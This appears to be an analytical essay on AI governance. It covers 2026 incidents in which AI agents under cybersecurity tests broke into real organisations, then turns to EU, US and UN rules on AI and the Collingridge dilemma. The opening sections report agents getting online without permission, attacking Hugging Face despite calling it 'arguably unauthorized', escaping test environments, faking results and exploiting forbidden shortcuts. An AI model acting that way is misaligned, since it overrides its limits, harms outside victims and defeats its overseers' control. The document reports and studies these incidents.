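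The agents don't seem to have been trying to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". That made the intrusion less destructive than it might have been, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a break-in.

Other developers then reported similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three real organisations across six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. In the most serious case, the model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according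 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

None of the outsiders had agreed to take part. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact before its announcement hadn't even noticed the intrusions.

The purpose of the tests also added to the danger. Companies switch off some safeguards during such tests to learn what a model can do without them. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened.

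Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had internet access, so this rate can't tell us how often Claude would attack real targets if it could. Still, at the same rate, a company that made a million such runs would expect about 43 break-ins, so a careful owner that uses its systems heavily could do more harm than a careless one that rarely uses them.

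### Human mistakes and the agents' own choices

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet. Google's case resembles Meta's and Anthropic's. All three companies used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, and their models had internet access that nobody had meant to give them.

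| Company | What people did | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reduced safeguards and let testing continue after early warnings | Got online without permission, worked together and attacked outsiders |
| Anthropic | Left internet access open and told the models there was none | Attacked real organisations; one of three models stopped on finding that its target was real |
| Meta | Left internet access open | Hacked another company |
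| Google | Left internet access open | Entered three companies' systems, then stopped |

People also contributed to OpenAI's incident. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, another team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this behaviour, because it sometimes rewarded agents that had used forbidden shortcuts. OpenAI had also set problems that may have had no solution. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

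California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company had chosen to test its models, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. On 20 September, OpenAI allegedly detected an escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, OpenAI was still slow to stop its agents two months after the Hugging Face attack, when it had good reason to be careful.

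Even so, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their task, and many kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the extra attacks didn't raise their scores, and they weren't what OpenAI wanted.

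Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the June warning, so their investigation can't show how much blame belongs to the staff who let testing continue.

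Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It instructed Claude to break into a target and falsely told it that there was no internet access, so Claude had some reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise. This explanation is less convincing for Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but this never led it to stop. Anthropic says the model assumed that the real company was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs in its detailed account.

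A newer model, Claude Mythos 5, correctly reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. An internal Claude research model stopped once it found evidence that its target was real. Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases. Only some of the Claude models kept going, although ETV Bharat says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop. Gemini and the internal Claude model had already broken in by the time they stopped.

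Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison, so newer models may not be more restrained in general. But if training taught these models to stop, their owners' care reduced the harm even though nobody was watching them.

The incidents show that a legitimate purpose isn't enough to protect outsiders. They can't show that intentions are irrelevant, because they include no malicious owner for comparison, and a malicious owner would be unlikely to publish a report. Even well-meaning owners don't always tell the public. Google made sure that the affected companies knew about its incidents, but it didn't disclose them publicly before The Wall Street Journal reported them. Its justification was that its safety measures had worked.

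Choosing a different well-meaning owner may not help much. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### What a stated purpose leaves out

A machine that can only fold shirts has the same purpose as a household robot that uses a general-purpose model to fold them. The folding machine's purpose describes nearly everything it can do, so a burglar who took it over could use it for little else. The robot might also be able to unlock the front door, use a kitchen knife or order things online. Its purpose exists only in its instructions, which a new owner or a hacker could quickly change.

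Even if nobody changes the instructions, the robot has to work out how to follow them. Mitchell and colleagues describe how people give up these choices step by step. In a simple program, people decide everything that happens. In a more autonomous agent, they decide which functions are available, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code. The owner's purpose may stay the same throughout, but an outsider who knows it can predict less and less about what the system will do to achieve it.

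A system's purpose can arguably warn people what it might do. The 2026 incidents happened during hacking tests, and a laundry robot has much less reason to break into a company. But OpenAI also found that an agent with an ordinary programming task, recreating a piece of software, instead exploited a security flaw to copy the original.

Capability and access are therefore better guides to the danger of a general-purpose system than its purpose. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) consider small, specialised systems less likely to pose severe risks in most cases, because they can do less and have fewer uses. Purpose still matters indirectly, since it influences what an owner connects the system to. A robot that only folds shirts doesn't need access to a bank account, and if the owner never grants it, the robot can't easily spend the owner's money.

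People who feel safer with a rescue robot than with one that photographs demonstrators are right to expect less deliberate harm from it. But how much they like an AI's purpose is little help in judging whether its controller could stop it.

### Better control can make the owner matter more

Suppose engineers cut the chance of loss of control from 5% to 1% for everyone. If the two risks are added, the careful owner's total risk falls to 1.1% and the malicious owner's to 11%. Both are safer than before, but the malicious owner is now 10 times as risky as the careful one, up from about 3 times.

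The malicious owner might also become more dangerous in absolute terms. A would-be dictator could do far more with a robot army that always obeys than with one that may turn on him. If better control raised the malicious owner's risk of misuse from 10% to 20%, that owner's total risk would rise from 15% to 21%, about 19 times the careful owner's.

Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Obedient machines could remove that check. Stix and colleagues describe a related, hypothetical scenario in which an AI company uses its most advanced systems to speed up its own research, and gains so much power out of public view that it disrupts democratic institutions. They treat this as a separate threat from loss of control because it could happen even if the systems do exactly what they are told.

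A company with good intentions can build a controllable system, but a new chief executive or a government may later take control of it. The system would obey its new controller, even a malicious one, as reliably as it obeyed the old one. This is one reason it matters whether rules are in place before such a system exists.

Systems that nobody can control don't necessarily make people safer. A robot that disobeys a dictator may still harm his victims. Developers could instead train a system to refuse certain orders, but that gives them power over the people who use it. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon saw the possibility of such refusals as a danger, while someone worried about mass surveillance might see it as a protection.

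Another answer is to prevent any one person from giving dangerous orders alone. Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies limit who may use their most advanced internal systems, create two bodies to oversee that use, and share information about the systems with selected government agencies. Suppose two officials must both approve an order, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to misuse the system. If their intentions are independent, there is a 1% chance that both do. If one official appoints the other and picks someone loyal, that chance could be close to 10%.

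## How do current laws treat different users and purposes?

Governments already limit who may give certain orders to an AI system, and for what purposes. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest such law. It bans some purposes, regulates others closely and leaves most alone, but it also gives developers of general-purpose models duties that don't depend on how people use the models. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed many of the Act's rules and added two bans.

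### Banned and high-risk purposes

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that most of the Act's prohibitions concern purposes rather than technologies. For example, nobody may use AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, or to read the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. The police may not use it to predict, solely from a personality profile, that someone will commit a crime. They may still use it to forecast where crimes will happen, a use that participants in the Royal Society's workshops discussed. The two new bans cover AI that creates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

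The tier below the bans covers high-risk uses, including hiring, marking exams, deciding on welfare benefits, policing, border control and the courts. AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, is high-risk too. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical records, state how accurate the systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. Deployers must put competent people in charge of that oversight. A system on the list can be exempt from these duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents, but not if it profiles people.

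The European Commission can add uses to the list, and the Act's criteria for doing so resemble the questions people ask about a patrol robot. The Commission must consider the system's purpose, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, whether those affected can realistically opt out, and how much power the deployer has over them. However, these criteria determine what goes on the list, not how strict the rules are in each case, so a hiring tool doesn't become exempt because applicants can ask for a human recruiter instead.

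Accuracy affected support more than anything else in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no fixed minimum, so a system that is right 85% of the time might be legal for one use and not for another.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
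| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI for abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the most consequential change. Until December 2027, a police force that buys software to judge the reliability of evidence must obey data protection law and the Act's prohibitions, but not the rules written for that kind of software.

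### Live facial recognition

The Act's most detailed limits on the police concern "real-time remote biometric identification", which mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. The police may use it in publicly accessible places only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, or to look for a person suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

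Even then, the country must have passed a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if the request is rejected they must stop and delete the data. They can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the match.

This ban would cover a patrol robot that recognises faces on a street or in a railway station. It probably wouldn't cover one in the locked entrance hall of an apartment building, where only residents and their guests may go. The ban also wouldn't apply if a shop ran the same robot in its own doorway to spot shoplifters, although data protection law might still forbid it. On the street, the Act is stricter with the police than with a private controller, even if their robots make the same mistakes. This difference gives some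 support to tenants who worry more once the police take over their robot.

The law classes searches of recorded footage as high-risk rather than banning them. From December 2027, police who use them to look for a particular suspect will generally need approval within 48 hours, and they may not search without a link to a crime or a missing person. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate. That could remove the second person's check in cases where a false match leads to an arrest.

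The Act makes much the same distinction as the American local officials who supported using AI to watch suspects but opposed using it to watch everyone. The distinction is less clear in a crowded station, where a camera has to scan every passing face to find one suspect. Approving a targeted search there also means approving a brief check on thousands of other people.

### Exemptions for homes and armies

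Because private users aren't deployers under the Act, a family with a household robot has none of a deployer's duties. This exemption covers only individuals, so a residents' association that runs a robot in the hall has the same duties as any other deployer. The robot's maker must still tell people that they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, and product safety law requires it to make the machine physically safe. These rules address the fear of injury that the Royal Society's researchers found.

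They do less for the family's cleaner, because the Act doesn't require the family to explain what the robot records or give her a way to refuse it. The exemption is there for a good reason, since few families could keep the records that a police force can. But it depends on who the buyer is, and the people most likely to object to the robot are often those who didn't buy it.

The Act's military exemption goes further. It covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and it applies to private contractors as well as armies. The exemption ends if the purpose changes. If an army lends its surveillance robot to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to the robot. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must also comply.

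The AI Act regulates software that marks exams, but it exempts military AI and leaves it to other laws. That includes the autonomous lethal system that people rated lowest in the nine-country survey. EU governments kept control of national security when they created the Union, so the exemption reflects a division of powers more than a judgement that military AI is safe.

### What the Pentagon requires

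The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive to the armed forces. It doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement when deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

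Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some weapons are exempt, depending on their purpose, their target and whether an operator supervises them. For example, a supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a staffed base does not need the review, but the same gun does if it can choose to fire at soldiers approaching the base. People who object to machines that target humans might welcome that distinction. But the exemption also appears to cover missile defence systems such as the Patriot, which has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

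The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, even if software found those targets and ranked them by priority. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this software should count as a weapon system too, because it may decide what to strike and when.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version. The order, written three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, limits suppliers rather than the military. It tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

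In April, the Pentagon approved but did not publish a revised doctrine on choosing military targets. The doctrine anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it predicts that American forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

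Internal rules also depend on people following them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the 10 officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The principles come from a memo rather than a binding instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches them to staff had filled three of its 10 posts. Ten projects can't represent all 300, but they show that a written safeguard may not reach the people building a weapon.

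### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. Countries have spent more than a decade discussing specific rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an agreement but not on its legal form, according to a United Nations transcript.

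The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Governments gave the expert group two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on a binding treaty, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

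About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure, including the countries that supporters most want to restrain.

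The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons should reassure people who mainly fear mistakes, but only a ban on targeting people would satisfy those who object on grounds of dignity.

Some governments have made weaker promises in the meantime. Around a third of the countries at a summit on military AI in February agreed to a declaration on how to govern it, but Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States and China, the two largest military powers there, did not join. Allies also use different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website, contrasts the American phrase about levels of judgement with Britain's "meaningful human control". An army could meet the American standard by reviewing a weapon carefully before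 a mission, but the British standard arguably requires it to keep some control during the attack.

### Rules that follow the developer

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models depend on what a model can do and who made it, rather than who uses it. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, although some open-source developers are exempt from this.

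Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can dispute this, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with fewer calculations.

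California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times as many. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also targets large developers of frontier models and gives them 72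 hours to report an incident.

So these laws cover misuse and loss of control, the two dangers Quinnipiac asked Americans to choose between. California's law also covers models a company uses only internally. This matters because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face. But the law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it too makes an exception for the army.

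### One model at home, with the police and in the army

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, 20 times the EU's threshold and twice California's. The company sells the model in both places, and a manufacturer builds it into robots. A family in an EU country buys one, a police force there uses another on the street, and the country's army uses a third.

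| Controller | Duties that attach | Duties that fall away |
|---|---|---|
| Family | The developer must test the model and report serious incidents. The manufacturer must make the robot safe and tell people that it uses AI. | The family has no deployer duties. |
| Police | Police may use live facial recognition only under the exceptions. If the robot's use is on the high-risk list, the manufacturer and the police also have duties from December 2027. | The exemption for private users ends, but the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has an exception for some crime-fighting systems. |
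| Army | The laws of war apply, along with any national military rules. | The AI Act's prohibitions, high-risk duties and transparency rules no longer apply to a purely military version of the robot. |

The developer keeps its duties under the AI Act through all three steps, because it still sells the model to civilians. If it had trained the model only for the army, it probably wouldn't have those duties either.

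Fewer legal duties may apply to the police robot than people expect. If it only follows intruders and calls an officer, without identifying anyone or assessing how likely they are to offend, it may not be on the high-risk list. It would then be regulated only slightly more than the family's robot, although it could still follow an innocent person down the street.

The result changes again if the robot goes to the US Army. An unarmed version that photographs enemy positions falls outside the Pentagon's directive. If it has a gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected, it must meet the directive's design and testing rules but does not need senior review. If it selects people as targets itself, it needs that review too. At this last step the American rules follow autonomy closely, as one would expect from the research on dread.

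### Should rules follow purpose or capability?

The main argument for basing rules on purpose is that it keeps duties in proportion to risk. The same model might suggest recipes to a cook and recommend prison sentences to a judge, and it would be wasteful to require the same records from both. Duties are also clearer when they apply to a particular setting. A hospital can test a diagnostic system on patients like its own and decide which doctor checks the results, whereas the model's developer may not know that the hospital exists.

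However, people often find new uses for a model after its release. A provider may sell a system for summarising documents, and a police force may then use it to judge whether witnesses are reliable. The AI Act partly addresses this by giving a provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The police then can't blame the original seller, but they may not know enough about the model to test it properly. And a criminal who repurposes a model will ignore the rule.

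Purpose-based exemptions have a different weakness, because a controller can try to choose which purpose to claim. A government that wants to watch demonstrators has a reason to describe the surveillance as national security rather than policing. Courts can reject that description, but only if somebody finds out about the surveillance and brings a case.

Rules based on what a model can do avoid some of this because they apply before anyone knows all its uses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities and keep it contained applies no matter who uses the model next.

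The number of calculations used to train a model is only a rough measure of its capability, though. Suppose that every year engineers halve the computation needed to reach a given ability. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take 0.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the EU's threshold but no less capable. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many harmless models. Revenue is no better as a measure of danger, since a small company can release a model that does a lot of harm, but a revenue threshold spares small firms costs they might not be able to pay.

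The more basic objection is that testing a model doesn't restrain a controller who is entitled to use it. If a developer proved that its model recognises faces almost perfectly and never disobeys, the model would be more useful to a police chief who wants a list of everyone at a demonstration. Only a rule about purpose, such as the EU's ban on live facial recognition, forbids him from making the list that way. But that ban does nothing about an agent that escapes from a test. Legislators who want to deal with both dangers need rules on both testing and purpose, even though companies whose systems fall under both will have more paperwork.

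## Why do rules made before systems become autonomous affect later control?

Legislators who want rules on both testing and purpose also have to decide when to make them. If they act while patrol robots still need an officer's approval to act, they have to guess what robots will do without it. If they wait until thousands of robots patrol without approval, they will know more, but police forces and manufacturers may by then depend on the robots as they are.

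David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

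Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, adds that the benefits of a new technology usually come quickly and go to particular people, who will defend it, while the harms tend to come later and fall on the wider public. But he finds the dilemma much weaker for some technologies. Engineers can predict much of what a new engine will emit because they already understand combustion. Nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a nuclear disaster, but a few competent organisations ran the reactors, and almost everyone agreed that safety should be strict.

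The most powerful AI models come from a small number of companies, which should make them easier to control. However, Parson calls AI a "weakly defined" technology, meaning that one name covers so many activities that a rule can easily apply to the wrong ones.

### What makes AI hard to change later?

Lock-in happens when an early choice becomes hard to change because other things now depend on it. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and it can happen with AI in several ways.

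Early rules affect later control most literally through technical design. A patrol robot that waits for an officer needs a reliable radio link, a screen that shows the officer what the robot sees, and a safe way to stand still. If the manufacturer leaves these out, a software update required by a later law can't add them all. A two-legged robot may fall on someone if an officer cuts its power, so a safe stop has to be part of how it balances.

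Contracts and dependence on a supplier also slow the replacement of an AI system. In September 2026, months after the order to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon was still preparing to move its classified work to other models. A town with one supplier and no spare budget might take longer.

Large investments have a similar effect. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge found that technologies are hard to redirect when they take years to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital and rely on specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train AI fit this description. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in electricity supply, in which planners built more power stations because they expected demand to grow, and consumers then used more electricity because more was available. By analogy, companies that build data centres hoping to run millions of autonomous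 agents have a strong reason to find work for those agents.

People can lose the skills that control requires. If robots take over all the night patrols, the officers who used to do them will retire or get out of practice. A later law that requires an officer's approval would then give the decision to someone who has never checked a dark entrance hall. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) expect competition to push companies, governments and armies to cut back on expensive human checks, because they may otherwise lose to rivals that do. People would then be giving AI systems influence without the systems having to plot for it.

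The people who gain from a technology also organise to protect it. The robot's maker, its shareholders and the landlord who no longer pays a night guard all know what they would lose under a new approval rule, while the tenants can't yet tell which of them the robot will wrongly follow next year.

A system may act faster than people can review its actions. An officer who needs 30 seconds to judge an alert can handle 120 an hour. If 50 robots each raise one alert a minute, the force needs 25 officers to review all 3,000 an hour. If an update makes the robots raise ten times as many, the force needs 250 officers. A police chief is more likely to drop the approval step, or let officers approve alerts without checking them, than to hire another 225 people.

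Rules also become harder to apply as more people learn to build the technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A government can inspect three developers but not every small firm or hobbyist, and Bernardi and colleagues think trying to do so would be undesirable.

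### What does it cost to wait?

A simple model shows when early action is worthwhile despite the uncertainty. Suppose a city can build an approval step into its patrol robots now, at a cost of *c*. Autonomous robots arrive with probability *p*. If they arrive and the city has no working control, retrofitting one costs *R*. The approval step proves unsuitable with probability *q*, in which case the city has to pay *R* anyway.

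The expected cost of waiting is *pR*. Acting early costs *c* for certain, plus *pqR* for the chance that autonomous robots arrive and the measure doesn't suit them. Acting early is therefore cheaper when *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*R*.

If *c* is €10 million, *R* is €40 million and *p* is 0.5, waiting has an expected cost of €20 million. Early action has an expected cost of €18 million if *q* is 0.4 (10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 40), but €22 million if *q* is 0.6. The two options cost the same when *q* is 0.5, meaning the early measure is as likely to fail as to work.

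Lock-in raises *R*, the cost of retrofitting, which favours acting early. Even if *q* is 0.6, early action is cheaper once *R* exceeds 50. The difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, is that *q* is usually high while *R* is still small, because nobody has seen the robots at work yet.

The city has options besides building a fixed control now or doing nothing. It could pay 12 for an adjustable control that costs only 15 to correct if it proves unsuitable. It could spend 3 on trials that reveal whether the fixed control would suit autonomous robots, then build it if it would and wait if it would not. Or it could prepare a rule that takes effect only when tests show that such robots are about to arrive.

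| What the city does | Expected cost if *q* = 0.4 | Expected cost if *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 20 | 20 |
| Builds a fixed control now | 18 | 22 |
| Builds an adjustable control now | 15 | 16.5 |
| Runs trials first | 17 | 19 |
| Builds the fixed control when tests give warning | 13 | 17 |

All three alternatives cost less than either waiting or building a fixed control, whichever value of *q* is right, so the city can act without first settling the argument about *q*. The costs in the last row hold only if the warning always comes in time. If it came too late half the time, they would rise to 16.5 and 18.5, which is still less than the cost of waiting.

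These numbers are invented, and a different set could favour waiting. The model also leaves out anyone the robots injure before the city fits the control, and some injuries are permanent. It doesn't specify who pays, either. A manufacturer that saves 10 now may not have to pay the 40 later, so waiting can be rational for the manufacturer even when early action is cheaper for the city.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge criticised his own dilemma and looked for ways to keep technology controllable. He recommended small, reversible decisions, several competing technical options, and low fixed costs wherever the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown.

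### Lasers, landmines and facial recognition

In October 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed specifically to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company had begun to advertise one and the United States had been developing others, but no army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the 1980 treaty under which countries now discuss autonomous weapons, and it has largely held.

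The treaty against blinding lasers seems a clear success for acting early, though other things also helped. Doctors already knew what a laser does to an eye, so governments could understand the harm without waiting for victims. In the model's terms, *q* was low. Armies also had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers and kept the lasers they valued most, such as those that measure distance or guide bombs, so they might have given up blinding lasers even without a treaty.

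Countries agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after decades of use had left mines in the ground in dozens of countries. Correcting the decision to use them was expensive, because a mine that costs a few dollars to make can cost hundreds to find and remove. More than 160 countries joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it because they feared a Russian attack.

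Although the mine ban came late, its members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. Campaigners could also point to the injuries mines had caused, evidence that no one had for lasers. The two bans differ in more than timing, since mines are cheap and many generals considered them useful for holding a border. The five withdrawals suggest that military need can undo a rule no matter when it was made, although the laser ban has not faced the same test.

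Autonomous weapons resemble both blinding lasers and mines in some ways. Like blinding lasers in 1995, the most advanced ones are not yet held by every army. But like mines, they could be cheap and useful to a country that fears invasion, and their most serious failures are harder to foresee than a laser's effect on an eye.

Facial recognition was already in partial use when American cities and states began restricting how police used it, and some of the restrictions were soon relaxed. San Francisco barred its own police from using it in 2019, when many other American forces already did. New Orleans restricted it in 2020 and relaxed the restriction in 2022, and Virginia did much the same between 2021 and 2022. Violent crime had risen in the meantime, which probably influenced both decisions to relax the rules, so lock-in doesn't fully explain them.

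Late control worked better in Detroit. Police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false facial recognition match, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. Whether a late rule is practical depends on what has to change, and *R* was fairly low here because the city had to change a procedure rather than rebuild its cameras.

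Parson adds an example of early control in research. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine genes from different organisms paused some experiments while experts assessed the danger, then continued under tighter laboratory rules. Nothing terrible happened, perhaps because they managed the risk well, because there was little risk, or, as Parson acknowledges, because everyone was lucky.

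### Proposals for acting before autonomy

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who wants to manage technologies "upstream", before they are deeply entrenched or something major has gone wrong. Proposals to do this for AI start at different points, from the design of the machine to the training of the model inside it.

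Specialists in human factors, who study how people and machines work together, want to start at the design stage. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2021), Paul Salmon and colleagues judged that all 15 categories of method they reviewed from their field could help to design an imagined artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks. They thought some of the methods would need extending. In *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), Salmon and nine other researchers broadly agreed that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, and wanted human-factors specialists to work with developers throughout a system's life. These are expert opinions, since nobody could test the methods on a system that didn't exist.

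A police officer who has seen a patrol robot send 200 correct alerts in a row may approve the next one without looking at it. Designers can require the officer to give a reason for approving an alert, or occasionally insert a false alert to check that the officer is paying attention. If they add these checks after the force has bought the robots, they may have to redesign the screen and retrain every officer.

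Other proposals concern how much freedom a system gets. Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role and suggest certificates that cap the level at which an agent may operate. A robot could then be certified to patrol only with an officer's approval, and its maker would need new evidence before removing the approval step. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in June 2026 banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. A ban would rule out this use before police forces have come to rely on it.

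Bengio and colleagues propose requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows (the last row of the table above). This should appeal to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance, because those who expect slow progress also expect the strict rules to stay inactive. But the proposal relies on tests that can detect a dangerous ability in time. Bengio and colleagues admit that current tests can reveal such an ability but can't reliably rule it out. They therefore want large safety margins, and want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe.

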